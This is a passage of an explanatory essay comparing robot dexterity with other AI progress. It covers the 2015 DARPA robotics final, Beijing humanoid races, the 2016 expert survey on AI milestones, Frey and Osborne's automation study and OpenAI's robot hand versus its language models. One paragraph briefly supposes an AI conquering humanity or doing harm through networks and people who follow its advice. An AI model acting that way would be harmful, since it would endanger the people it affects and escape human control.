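Some commentators used the contest to calm fears about AI and robots, starting before it took place. In May, Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, quoted Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates's fears about AI, replied "Not so fast", and offered the coming final as a reality check. At the event, Rodney Brooks joked that anyone worried about the robot apocalypse "just needs to keep their doors closed". Keay, who reported the joke, wrote that people afraid of robots taking their jobs or killing them in bed could "sleep a little sounder tonight". Engadget's *We're not doomed* (2015) recommended a video of the robots falling to nervous readers.

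*In the event of robot apocalypse, just wait for a system crash* (Dalton, 2015) argued in earnest that the footage from the challenge "punctures the myth of the supreme power of artificial intelligence", and recommended it to anyone who worried about superintelligent AI. Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* brought the essay to a larger audience.

There are two inferences here. One is that AI had not come very far. The other is that AI was not dangerous.

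The falls were weak evidence about progress, partly because everyone expected them. Markoff had written that the robots would probably fail at many of the tasks and that some falls might be inevitable. Take someone who thought there was a 50% chance that general AI was near, and who was 95% sure that the robots would do badly. To be consistent, that 50% has to equal the average of the two chances they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

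0.50 = 0.95 × (chance after a bad show) + 0.05 × (chance after a good show).

The chance after a good show can't be more than 1, so the chance after a bad show can't be less than (0.50 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or about 47%. The falls could therefore have lowered this person's estimate by at most three percentage points. The known clumsiness of robots might still have been a good reason to start below 50%, but the contest added little to it. Keay wrote that the robots had driven cars and climbed stairs far better than expected. Anyone surprised by how well they did should, if anything, have become slightly more inclined to think that AI was close.

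The contest was also a poor sample of AI. People did most of the high-level thinking, so the results were weak evidence of how well machines could think. Atkeson and colleagues add that specialists in hardware and control dominated many of the teams, which were weaker in perception and reasoning and often made do with standard software. The field had trouble recruiting AI researchers because companies working on self-driving cars were hiring any student who knew about perception and autonomy.

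Pratt had a better argument for pessimism than the robots' falls. He told Markoff that machine perception had made extraordinary progress in five years but that "cognition", by which he meant the higher-level processes needed for planning and real autonomy, had made little. This claim was about cognition itself, and it was reasonable in 2015.

One premise of Dalton's essay works against its conclusion. He warned that machines "are good at doing different things", so people are wrong to expect a machine that does one hard thing to do everything else too. If he is right, a machine's failure to open a door is no better a guide to its other abilities than its success at multiplication.

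The inference about danger is weaker. A closed door did protect people from the robots of 2015, and Keay was right that those robots weren't about to take anyone's job. But Musk, Hawking and Gates were worried about AI in general, and a door doesn't stop software that does harm through a network or through people who follow its advice. Dalton did have one argument that applies to software. He borrowed the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's point that computers still crashed about as often as they had 40 years earlier, so a conquered human race would only have to wait for the next crash. This assumes that the AI runs on one machine or that all its copies crash together.

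### The objections, and what happened next

Several people objected at the time, mostly by pointing to the trend. Templeton noted that robots in the trials 18 months earlier had been on tethers and under much closer human control. Atkeson and colleagues called the message that robots are slow and fall down "superficial", and regretted that DARPA itself had released one of the most popular videos of falls. Hackaday (2015) wrote that readers were probably safe from the Terminator "for at least a couple of years", but reminded them of DARPA's races for driverless cars. In 2004 no car got further than about seven miles along a 150-mile desert course, and a year later five cars finished. Sofge, who called the robotics contest a failure, drew the same comparison and wanted DARPA to hold another robotics contest with harder tasks.

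The comparison with cars turned out to be much too optimistic. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes 33 timed runs by a NASA humanoid in a simulated bomb-disposal task. The robot succeeded in 19 runs, fell in 10, and got stuck in a position it couldn't walk out of in the other four. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) reports on a contest for remotely controlled robots. Humanoids still fell there, and the only teams whose humanoids stayed up had replaced the legs with wheels.

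Doors took a long time too. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, follows the work of IHMC, the runner-up of 2015:

| Date | What IHMC's robots did |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Got through a pull door in 106 seconds, with markers to help the robot find it |
| March 2024 | Got through a door with a push bar in 14 seconds, without stopping |
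| July 2024 | Tried three doors in a row, cleared two and fell going through the third |
| January 2026 | Opened a door 33 times in a row while standing in front of it |

The researchers ended the last of these tests because they were bored.

People who laughed at the robots had judged them correctly for most of a decade, but they were wrong to treat them as a guide to the rest of AI. ChatGPT was holding fluent conversations with the public by the end of 2022, about 20 months before a robot from one of the leading humanoid laboratories fell in a doorway. The robots of 2015 had already failed as a measure of AI, judging by the order in which abilities arrived.

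### How robots learned to walk in simulation

The robots in Pomona mostly walked using control programs that engineers wrote by hand, with equations for the forces on the body and a plan for each footstep. In the following years, many laboratories switched to reinforcement learning.

Trial and error is hard on a real robot. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a legged robot can damage itself long before it has learned anything. They got around this with a method that needs relatively few attempts, and a small robot called Minitaur learned to walk with it in the real world. The more common solution is to let the robot do its falling inside a computer. The process goes roughly like this:

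1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot, with the right weights, joints and motors, in a program that calculates how bodies move and collide.
2. A neural network, which at first makes random movements, controls the copy. Many times a second it takes in the angles of the joints, the tilt of the body and the speed at which the robot should be going, and puts out a command for each joint.
3. The program scores every moment of the attempt. It might give a point for being upright and deduct something for going at the wrong speed or wasting energy.
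4. Thousands of copies try at once, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that movements that led to better scores than expected become more likely.
5. As the copies improve, the program gives them rougher ground.
6. Engineers load the finished network onto the real robot.

Nobody has to write a rule about balance, because a robot that falls loses all the points it could have earned afterward. Suppose the program scores the robot 50 times a second, a decent walk earns 0.75 points each time, and a fall ends the attempt. A robot that stays up for 20 seconds collects 750 points, while one that walks equally well but falls after two seconds collects 75.

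The large number of copies makes up for this inefficiency. If 4,000 simulated robots each practise for ten minutes, together they get nearly 28 days of practice. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used thousands of copies on a graphics processor and cut the training time by several orders of magnitude, to minutes. The scoring was fairly simple and didn't favour any particular gait. The result worked on a real robot, although the aim was to train quickly and other methods could have produced a sturdier walk.

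No simulation is quite right. Atkeson and colleagues list things their models of even simple robots had gotten wrong, including friction that changes with dust, dirt and leaking oil, parts that bend, and delays in the computer's messages. In 2015 they doubted that more testing in simulation would have helped much. A network trained on one exact value for friction may well depend on that value, causing the robot to slip on a real floor.

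Engineers deal with this by varying the conditions in the simulation. Some copies of the robot walk on slippery floors and others on grippy ones. Some are a few kilograms too heavy, some have weak motors, and some get shoved from the side. The network usually can't read these values directly, so it has to learn a way of walking that works for all of them. If the range of conditions is wide enough to include those the real robot faces, the same way of walking should work there too. The robot may still fall if the real floor is more slippery than any of the simulated ones.

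Walking suits this method unusually well. A walking robot mostly makes contact through the soles of its feet, on ground that is hard and stays still, so the simulation has few contacts to get right. If one step is slightly bad, the next can often correct it. Success is also easy to score, because a program can measure speed and detect a fall without human judgement. Hands make many more kinds of contact, which is one reason simulation has helped less with manipulation.

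The robots in Pomona illustrate how awkward extra contacts are. None of them held the handrail on the stairs or steadied itself against a door frame, though Atkeson and colleagues remark that even drunk people do so. Holding a rail makes climbing physically easier but complicates the calculations, because the forces change abruptly whenever the hand grips or lets go.

Robots also improved without learning in simulation. IHMC's robot got through a door in 14 seconds largely through the work of people who specified its actions one by one in an editor. Calvert recounts that a colleague spent "weeks and weeks" labelling images by hand so that the robots could recognise the objects they had to use. Most of this work is unnecessary for a robot that only has to walk across a floor.

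### The Beijing races

In April 2025 Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside one for people. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* that 21 robots started and six finished. All six took more than two and a half hours, and most robots needed an operator to guide them throughout, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

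The second race, on 19 April 2026, had more than 100 teams. A robot called Lightning (some reports translate its name as Flash), made by the phone company Honor, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds in Lisbon a month earlier. Lightning averaged about 25 kilometres an hour, and Kiplimo about 22.

The course had slopes of up to 8% and turns of nearly 90 degrees, and Lightning navigated it on its own. Almost 40% of the robots could run without remote control. The organisers encouraged this by multiplying the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, so a 50-minute run counted as an hour.

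In August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100m in 9.39 seconds at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Usain Bolt's world record, set in 2009, is 9.58 seconds. Three days later, a robot ran 8.86 seconds. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) identifies it as Tiangong Ultra and gives Lightning's time as 8.94 seconds. A robot has since run 8.64 seconds.

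These achievements would have surprised anyone who had judged humanoids by the videos from Pomona, but the machines are specialised. *荣耀晒闪电机器人最新战报* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Lightning as a robot for fast running and endurance. It is 169 centimetres tall, with 95-centimetre legs, and has liquid cooling to stop its motors from overheating. In the half-marathon, staff followed the autonomous robots in vehicles in case a battery ran low or got too hot, and teams could change a battery in under ten seconds.

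It is also unclear how much of the speed comes from AI, since more powerful legs can make a robot faster without making it more intelligent. Training in simulation helped make robots steady on their feet, but Zhao Mingguo, a robotics researcher at Tsinghua University, attributes the rapid progress largely to stronger motors, better cooling and more flexible joints.

At the end of its 8.86-second sprint, the robot hit a padded barrier and fell over, with sparks coming from its waist. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), Dennis Hong, who builds robots at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone because balance and impacts get much harder to handle at speed. He thought the fall raised more important questions, such as whether a robot can stop safely, notice an unexpected obstacle, and keep working after recovering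 from a mistake.

### What superhuman running says about general intelligence

Running faster than Bolt is very weak evidence of general intelligence. Cars and horses have long been faster than people. A network that controls running turns readings from joints and balance sensors into motor commands, which requires no understanding of what a race is. AI can also gain language and programming skills without being able to run, since language models could write software and hold conversations before any humanoid had finished a half-marathon.

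If the robots' falls in 2015 were evidence that general AI was far away, then robots that stay upright must be evidence that it is closer, and a robot that outruns every human should be alarming. Few people seem to have drawn that conclusion in August 2026. If people were right not to be alarmed by the sprint, most of the comfort they took from the falls was unjustified too.

The contest in Pomona involved a series of different tasks, including some for the hands, whereas a sprint is a single task on a known track, so success in Pomona could reasonably tell us more about a robot than success in a sprint. In a survey in the 2010s, AI researchers predicted dates for milestones that included a robot outrunning people over five kilometres, folding laundry and writing essays. There is no reason why these should all arrive together.

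The races provide little evidence for or against Brooks's older claim that reasoning would be fairly simple once machines could move and sense well. He could fairly argue that a robot that needs a padded wall to stop it after a sprint does not yet move and sense well, and that even insects do both better.

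## Forecasts of the 2010s that dated laundry, essays and theorems

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a school essay and proving publishable theorems. Of these three, they expected laundry first, essays four years later and theorems more than 30 years after that. The forecasts are a good test of robot skill as a measure of AI because they gave dates for both physical and intellectual tasks before anyone knew the order in which machines would master them.

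### How the survey arrived at its dates

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 21% replied. Each respondent judged a few of the 32 tasks, picked at random, so only 30 people judged laundry, 42 judged essays and 31 judged theorems.

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year, should it choose to. Respondents therefore didn't have to guess whether any laboratory would try. But this makes the forecasts harder to score, since a task may be feasible long before anyone does it.

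Some respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a cumulative gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, which gave that person's probability for every future year. They then averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. They call this year the median, although it isn't the middle respondent's answer.

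The two ways of asking often produced different dates, though they should have produced the same ones. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the same survey, lists the median answers to each version. The median time until an even chance of a good history essay was seven years among people who named years and 20 years among people who gave probabilities. The combined figure was 9.6 years.

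Forecast dates also depend on how the answers are combined. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 data by taking the median of each curve parameter across respondents instead of averaging the curves. This moved the date for beating professional testers at every Atari game from early 2025 to late 2033. A forecast that looks a few years wrong may therefore be off because of the method used to combine the answers.

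### Eight forecasts and what happened

The dates below count from the middle of the survey period.

| Task | Median years until feasible | Implied date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 5.6 | Early 2022 | Apparently unmet |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | Summer 2024 | Met in 2021 |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions | 8.4 | Late 2024 | Apparently unmet |
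| Write a history essay that earns high grades at school | 9.6 | Early 2026 | Met by 2023 |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 11.8 | Early 2028 | Met in April 2026, judging by pace |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33.0 | Mid-2049 | Unclear |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | Early 2050 | Met by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of them too | 43.4 | Late 2059 | Proofs in 2026; choice of theorems unclear |

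These experts thought a robot would match a shop worker at folding clothes before a program could write a good school essay, and decades before one could do original mathematics. They expected laundry before essays in both versions of the survey question. People who named years gave 5.5 for laundry and seven for essays, and people who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 55% for laundry and 25% for essays. LEGO was expected before essays in one version and after them in the other.

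Their answers about jobs follow a similar pattern. AI Impacts reports that respondents who named years gave an even chance that surgeons would be automated within 30 years and AI researchers within 50, even though surgeons need very skilled hands.

Anyone who trusted this timetable could have felt falsely reassured about the pace of AI. In early 2022 robots still couldn't fold clothes like a shop worker, so AI seemed to be behind schedule, and readers might naturally have expected it to write essays later than forecast too. ChatGPT, which could write essays, came out that November.

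### Judging the everyday tasks

The survey's wording leaves plenty of room to argue about when AI has met each milestone. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded all 32 in 2023 with the help of other judges, and admitted that the grading was hard and subjective.

Alexander dates the Python milestone to 2021, about three years before the survey's combined forecast. The task was to write a program such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort sorting lists. Language models learn from huge amounts of code, which surely includes many copies of quicksort, so they met the milestone only if "given only" restricts the request and not the training data. That reading seems more natural, since nobody expects a human programmer to have never seen quicksort.

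Alexander dates the essay milestone to 2023, again about three years early. The essay had to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looks for passages copied from existing texts. A language model that composes new sentences can easily pass them. Detectors of AI writing came later, so an essay that fails one could still meet the milestone as the respondents understood it. Whether the essays of 2023 deserved high grades depended on the teacher and on how many attempts the student made. By 2026, AI writes publishable mathematics, which leaves little doubt that it can also write an essay that deserves a high grade.

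The bestseller forecast is harder to settle. The survey's criterion was a novel or story good enough to make the New York Times bestseller list, but books make that list through sales, which depend on publicity and the author's name as well as the writing. An AI could therefore write a good enough novel that sold too few copies to make the list. The forecast also has more than 20 years left to run.

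Only two of the eight, laundry and LEGO, are overdue, and both are manual tasks. Robots still have trouble with shirts, and none appears to have met the survey's requirement of building every kind of LEGO set with general-purpose hardware. The laundry forecast now looks badly wrong, because the median respondent among those who named years was 90% confident that the task would be feasible by mid-2026.

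### The five-kilometre race

The survey asked for a two-legged robot that could beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. Nobody seems to have staged that race, but the Beijing half-marathon of April 2026 is a fair substitute. The winning robot took 50 minutes 26 seconds, or 3,026 seconds, to cover 21.0975 kilometres:

3,026 ÷ 21.0975 × 5 ≈ 717 seconds, or 11 minutes 57 seconds per 5 km.

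Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia set a 5 km road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds in 2021. The robot averaged 52 seconds less per 5 km, over more than four times the distance. A laboratory with such a robot could presumably win a 5 km race within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires. The robot's run came about two years before the researchers' forecast date of early 2028.

Robots went on to beat men's records at 400 and 1,500 metres in August, although Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out that they ran under their own rules. Robots thus reached the race milestone early and the laundry milestone late. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reports that people who build robots consider sprinting the easy part. By contrast, the researchers of 2016 expected folding to be feasible about six years before the race.

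### The Putnam contest and publishable theorems

The survey's worst misses were in mathematics, and they erred in the opposite direction from laundry.

The Putnam is an annual six-hour contest for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico, with 12 problems worth ten points each. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students took part in December 2025, the median score was 2 out of 120, and the best was 110. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's AI system, writing its proofs in Lean, solved eight of the same problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days.

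On a strict reading, that wasn't yet good enough, because eight perfect solutions earn 80 points, well short of the best student, and the contestants didn't get extra days. But a system that solves all 12 problems within days is probably less than a year from solving them within the time limit. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The best AI systems had scored 35 out of 42 the year before. After the research results of that autumn, there is little reason to doubt that a leading laboratory could match the best Putnam entrants.

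The forecast was about 24 years too late, and the actual date fell outside the forecast range. Among respondents who named years, the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of reaching this standard by 2031.

The milestone for research mathematics was more demanding. An AI had to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in the top journals of 2016, and it had to come up with the theorems as well as the proofs.

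The quality of AI's mathematical results is no longer in question. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). In October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in all directions. Human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

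"Routinely" also seems fair. Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions at once. Most presumably wouldn't get into top journals, but even a small fraction would be more than most mathematicians publish there in a lifetime.

Autonomy is harder to judge from outside, since Levent Alpöge and Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis together. The requirement to generate theorems is even harder to judge. The famous results of 2026 answer questions that people had already asked, one of them in 1859, and thinking of a question worth asking is a different skill from answering it. AI systems do invent statements on the way to a proof. AxiomProver's solution to the first Putnam problem alone contains 23 theorems in Lean's sense, which covers any statement with a proof, but hardly anyone would want to read those 23 in a journal.

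Even a simpler test was hard to score. The forecaster who wrote Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, decided in the summer that the prediction had failed, and then found the case more ambiguous than expected. This reassessment came before the results of October and November.

The hard part of the milestone, proving theorems of that quality, arrived about 33 years earlier than forecast, though one clause of the milestone remains unresolved. AI Impacts warned readers not to confuse "math research" in the survey with being a math researcher, which would involve much more and should come later.

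### Did the experts forecast well?

Alexander at first praised the 2016 survey highly. By early 2023, six milestones had arrived earlier than forecast and six were late, so the experts had shown no general bias towards optimism or pessimism. They had also picked the right year for history essays, an accuracy Alexander called "mind-boggling".

That success depends on which answers we use. Alexander used the answers of people who had named years, and their forecast for essays, 2023, was exactly right. The combined forecast from all respondents was 2026, three years too late, and the forecast from people who gave probabilities was 2036, 13 years too late.

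Reviewers also disagree about which milestones have been met. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as met in March 2020, when DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human benchmark. Alexander still listed it as unmet three years later. With only about a dozen milestones resolved, a few such decisions can change the overall score.

Forecasts can also be early as often as they are late and still put tasks in the wrong order, which is the mistake that matters for robots. If a forecaster dates laundry too early and theorems too late, the errors partly cancel in the average, even though the order is backwards. A forecaster who was ten years late on every task would have had the order right, and would have been more useful to anyone who wanted to know what AI would be able to do first.

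### What researchers said in later surveys

Researchers repeated the survey in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the results seem to conflict. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about 18 of the original milestones and found that the forecasts for 13 had moved earlier. The forecast for a bestseller moved about 25 years earlier, the Putnam 29 and publishable theorems 12. But in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts for 18 milestones with those from their 2022 and 2023 surveys, and found that 15 had moved later.

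Part of the difference probably comes from how the answers were combined. The method Zhang and colleagues used, applied to the 2016 data, gives 2059 instead of 2049 for the bestseller, which leaves more room for the date to move earlier. The wording can't explain the difference, because the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve each task and make it public. That is a stricter test than whether the task is feasible, and it should have produced later dates.

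Another part is simply that time had passed. Someone who says "about six years" in 2016 and again in 2022 has moved the forecast six years later without changing the answer. Alexander compared the two surveys, again using only people who had named years, so the dates differ somewhat from those in the first table:

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | 6 years later |
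| Laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | 5.5 years later |
| History essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years later |
| Any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year later |
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 1 year earlier |
| Bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | 14 years earlier |
| Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027 | 24 years earlier |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 29 years earlier |

By the summer of 2022, the researchers had come to expect essays before laundry, and they had moved their forecasts for mathematics earlier by decades. For laundry and the race, they mostly predicted the same wait as before. That was too long for running, since a robot reached the required pace less than four years later.

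The researchers also gave dates that were too late for tasks AI could already do or almost do. They expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, although Alexander judged that it had been doing so since 2021. By the judges' count, ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. Across the whole list, the order in which they expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so when Alexander wrote, perhaps because no leading laboratory had tried very hard.

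The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, was the first after ChatGPT. Forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier than in 2022, and the average shift across all 32 was about a year earlier. Grace and colleagues also added some new tasks, including two that bear directly on the comparison between robots and theorems. One was to install the electrical wiring in a new house from a one-sentence instruction. The other was to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Respondents expected the robot electrician first, and put the Millennium problem later than 2047. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, took three years, but a mathematician helped, so under a strict reading it might not count as done without further human input.

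In the same survey, AI researchers wrote down an occupation they thought would be among the last for machines to take over. They tended to name work much like their own. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. No manual trade was in the top five.

These answers may not reflect much thought. The survey also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for every occupation. The two events should be close together, but the forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what would happen, but better evidence that experts in 2016 found it plausible that robots would soon have useful hands.

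### Frey and Osborne's barriers to automation

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), published three years before the first survey, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, asked which jobs computers and robots could take over. They gave dexterity a very different role, listing the perception and handling of objects as one of three kinds of ability that would limit automation, alongside creative intelligence and social intelligence.

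They turned this into numbers as follows:

1. With the help of other machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing cases they felt sure about.
2. They described 702 occupations, including those 70, by nine ratings from O\*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for handling objects. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social skill.
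3. A statistical program learned from the 70 labelled cases how the ratings went with the labels, and gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They counted the workers in every occupation with a probability above 70%.

Frey and Osborne judged that machines could technically do the jobs of 47% of American workers, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not estimate how many employers would actually replace people, but many readers took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

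Of the barriers Frey and Osborne identified, dexterity has held up best, and on this point they did better than the 352 researchers who expected good laundry robots by 2022. But their program didn't make full use of it, and gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of being automatable. A likely reason is that the O\*NET ratings compare jobs by human standards. Surgeons score high on finger dexterity, and jobs that most adults could learn score lower. Robots can't match even an ordinary adult's dexterity in a kitchen, so the scale provides little information about the range where robots fail.

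Creativity has proved a much weaker barrier to automation. The program put the probability of automation at about 5% for mathematicians and about 4% for writers, among the lowest of all occupations. AI has since done some of the most original work in mathematics. Mathematicians also teach and decide what to work on, so the whole occupation isn't automated, but originality no longer protects it. Frey and Osborne made the same mistake about creativity as the survey respondents.

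Social skill is the hardest of the three to assess. Language models can hold a sympathetic conversation or argue a case, so the verbal part of social skill is less of a barrier to automation than it was. But caring for a frail person also means lifting and washing them, which requires manual skills that are difficult for robots. People may also want a human nurse or negotiator even if a machine could do as well.

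Frey and Osborne treated dexterity and creativity as separate barriers, and their method does not require machines to overcome one before the other. Robots struggled with shirts for a decade after the paper appeared in 2013, which gave its readers good reason to think that cooks were safer from automation than the program suggested, but no new information about how safe mathematicians were.

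## OpenAI's household robot and its language models: two projects from one laboratory

In June 2016, while machine-learning researchers were still answering the survey about laundry and essays, a six-month-old laboratory called OpenAI published *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016). It wanted an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, and a program that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language and ask questions if the description was ambiguous. It planned to measure its progress with a test that mixed games, robotics and language tasks, so robot skill was part of how OpenAI would measure intelligence.

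OpenAI knew of methods for particular robot tasks, and thought that learning algorithms could eventually become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot. It was less sure how to approach language. There were promising methods for translation and answering questions, but it knew of none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions, and it expected to have to develop new ones. CBS News' *Elon Musk's OpenAI hopes to develop a robot butler* focused on the robot and presented the language goal as one of the butler's features.

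About six and a half years later, OpenAI had a program that could hold a conversation, and no robotics team.

| Year | Robots at OpenAI | Language models at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A real hand turns a block | The first GPT model |
| 2019 | The hand turns a Rubik's Cube | GPT-2 |
| 2020 | The robotics team winds down | GPT-3 |
| 2022 | No team | ChatGPT |
| 2024 | A new team starts | o1, trained to reason through problems |
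| 2026 | The new team merges into other groups | GPT-6 Astra |

### The hand and the Rubik's Cube

OpenAI spent more than two years teaching a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), OpenAI chose this task because it believed that a hand capable of such complex manipulation would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. The hand had existed for 15 years, so any advance had to come mainly from the software.

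A standard solving program worked out the moves for the Rubik's Cube, and the neural network controlled the robot hand that made them. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes the real problem as sensing and control. The network had to turn the top face by 90 degrees, or roll the cube over in the palm to bring another face to the top, dozens of times without dropping it.

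OpenAI's robot hand practised in simulation by reinforcement learning, much as robots learn to walk. The project began in May 2017, and by July a simulated hand had solved a simulated cube. A year later the real hand could still only turn a plain block. According to Akkaya and colleagues, it completed a median of 13 turns in a row before it failed, and the testers stopped at 50. MIT Technology Review probably misread this result when it reported that the hand succeeded "just 13 out of 50 times". Rodney Brooks told the magazine that the hand would not fit into an industrial workflow any time soon, but that this was fine for research.

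Skills practised in simulation were hard to transfer to a real cube, whose pieces flex, stick and snap into place in ways that nobody could model exactly. As with walking robots, OpenAI had been varying the simulated conditions within ranges that its engineers chose by hand. A network trained this way averaged about two moves on the real cube. OpenAI then automated the choice of ranges. Training began with one fixed simulation, and the program widened the range of cube sizes, weights and surfaces each time the network did well enough. The best network trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and averaged about 27 moves on the real cube.

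The final test was ten attempts at a sequence of 43 moves, including as many face turns as the hardest possible scramble requires. Cameras tracked the cube's position. The researchers tried tracking the angles of its faces both with sensors inside a special cube and with cameras alone.

| How the computer tracked the faces | Completed half the sequence | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
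| Cameras alone | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI announced success rates of 60% for easier scrambles and 20% for the hardest, without mentioning that these came from the cube with the sensors.

The hand was more skilful than a 20% success rate suggests. If every move is equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance of completing 43 in a row means a success rate per move of

0.20^(1/43) ≈ 0.963, or about 96%.

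To finish the sequence nine times out of ten, the hand would need to get 99.75% of moves right. That is one failure in about 400 moves, instead of one in 27. (The moves weren't really equally likely to succeed, since the hand dropped the cube more often early on, before the network had adjusted to it.)

OpenAI wound down its robotics team in 2020, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba, who had worked on the hand, revealed this the following year on a Weights & Biases podcast, *What could make AI conscious?* VentureBeat reported his explanation that OpenAI made "gigantic progress" wherever it had access to data, and that a lack of data had held robotics back. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes him saying that the team had originally expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself.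 Within days, VentureBeat (2021) suggested, rightly as it turned out, that OpenAI might build better systems by working on language and code, and then apply those systems to robotics.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It was trained on the text of about eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could write several more paragraphs, though it often strayed from the subject. It could also summarise and translate a little, but badly, as OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for either task.

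GPT-3 followed in 2020. It had a similar design but 175 billion parameters, and it was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A user could type a few examples of a task, such as questions with their answers, and GPT-3 would often complete the next one correctly with no further training.

It was still awkward to talk to, because a program that continues text may respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI therefore trained its models further on replies that people had written, which is imitation learning. People also ranked the models' replies, and OpenAI used the rankings as a score for reinforcement learning. ChatGPT came out of this work in November 2022. It could hold a conversation, discuss a document and follow fairly complex instructions. In 2016, OpenAI had known of no promising method for producing these abilities.

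### Text comes with the answers

Zaremba attributes the two projects' different results to the supply of data. That explanation fits OpenAI's experience and that of other companies better than spending does. The comparison within OpenAI isn't a clean experiment, because the company spent far more on language after GPT-2 and its robotics team closed before ChatGPT existed. But other companies continued to spend heavily on robots and didn't produce a reliable household robot either.

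A language model does most of its learning by predicting the next token. At each point in a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the *loss*:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of ln p(token | everything before it).

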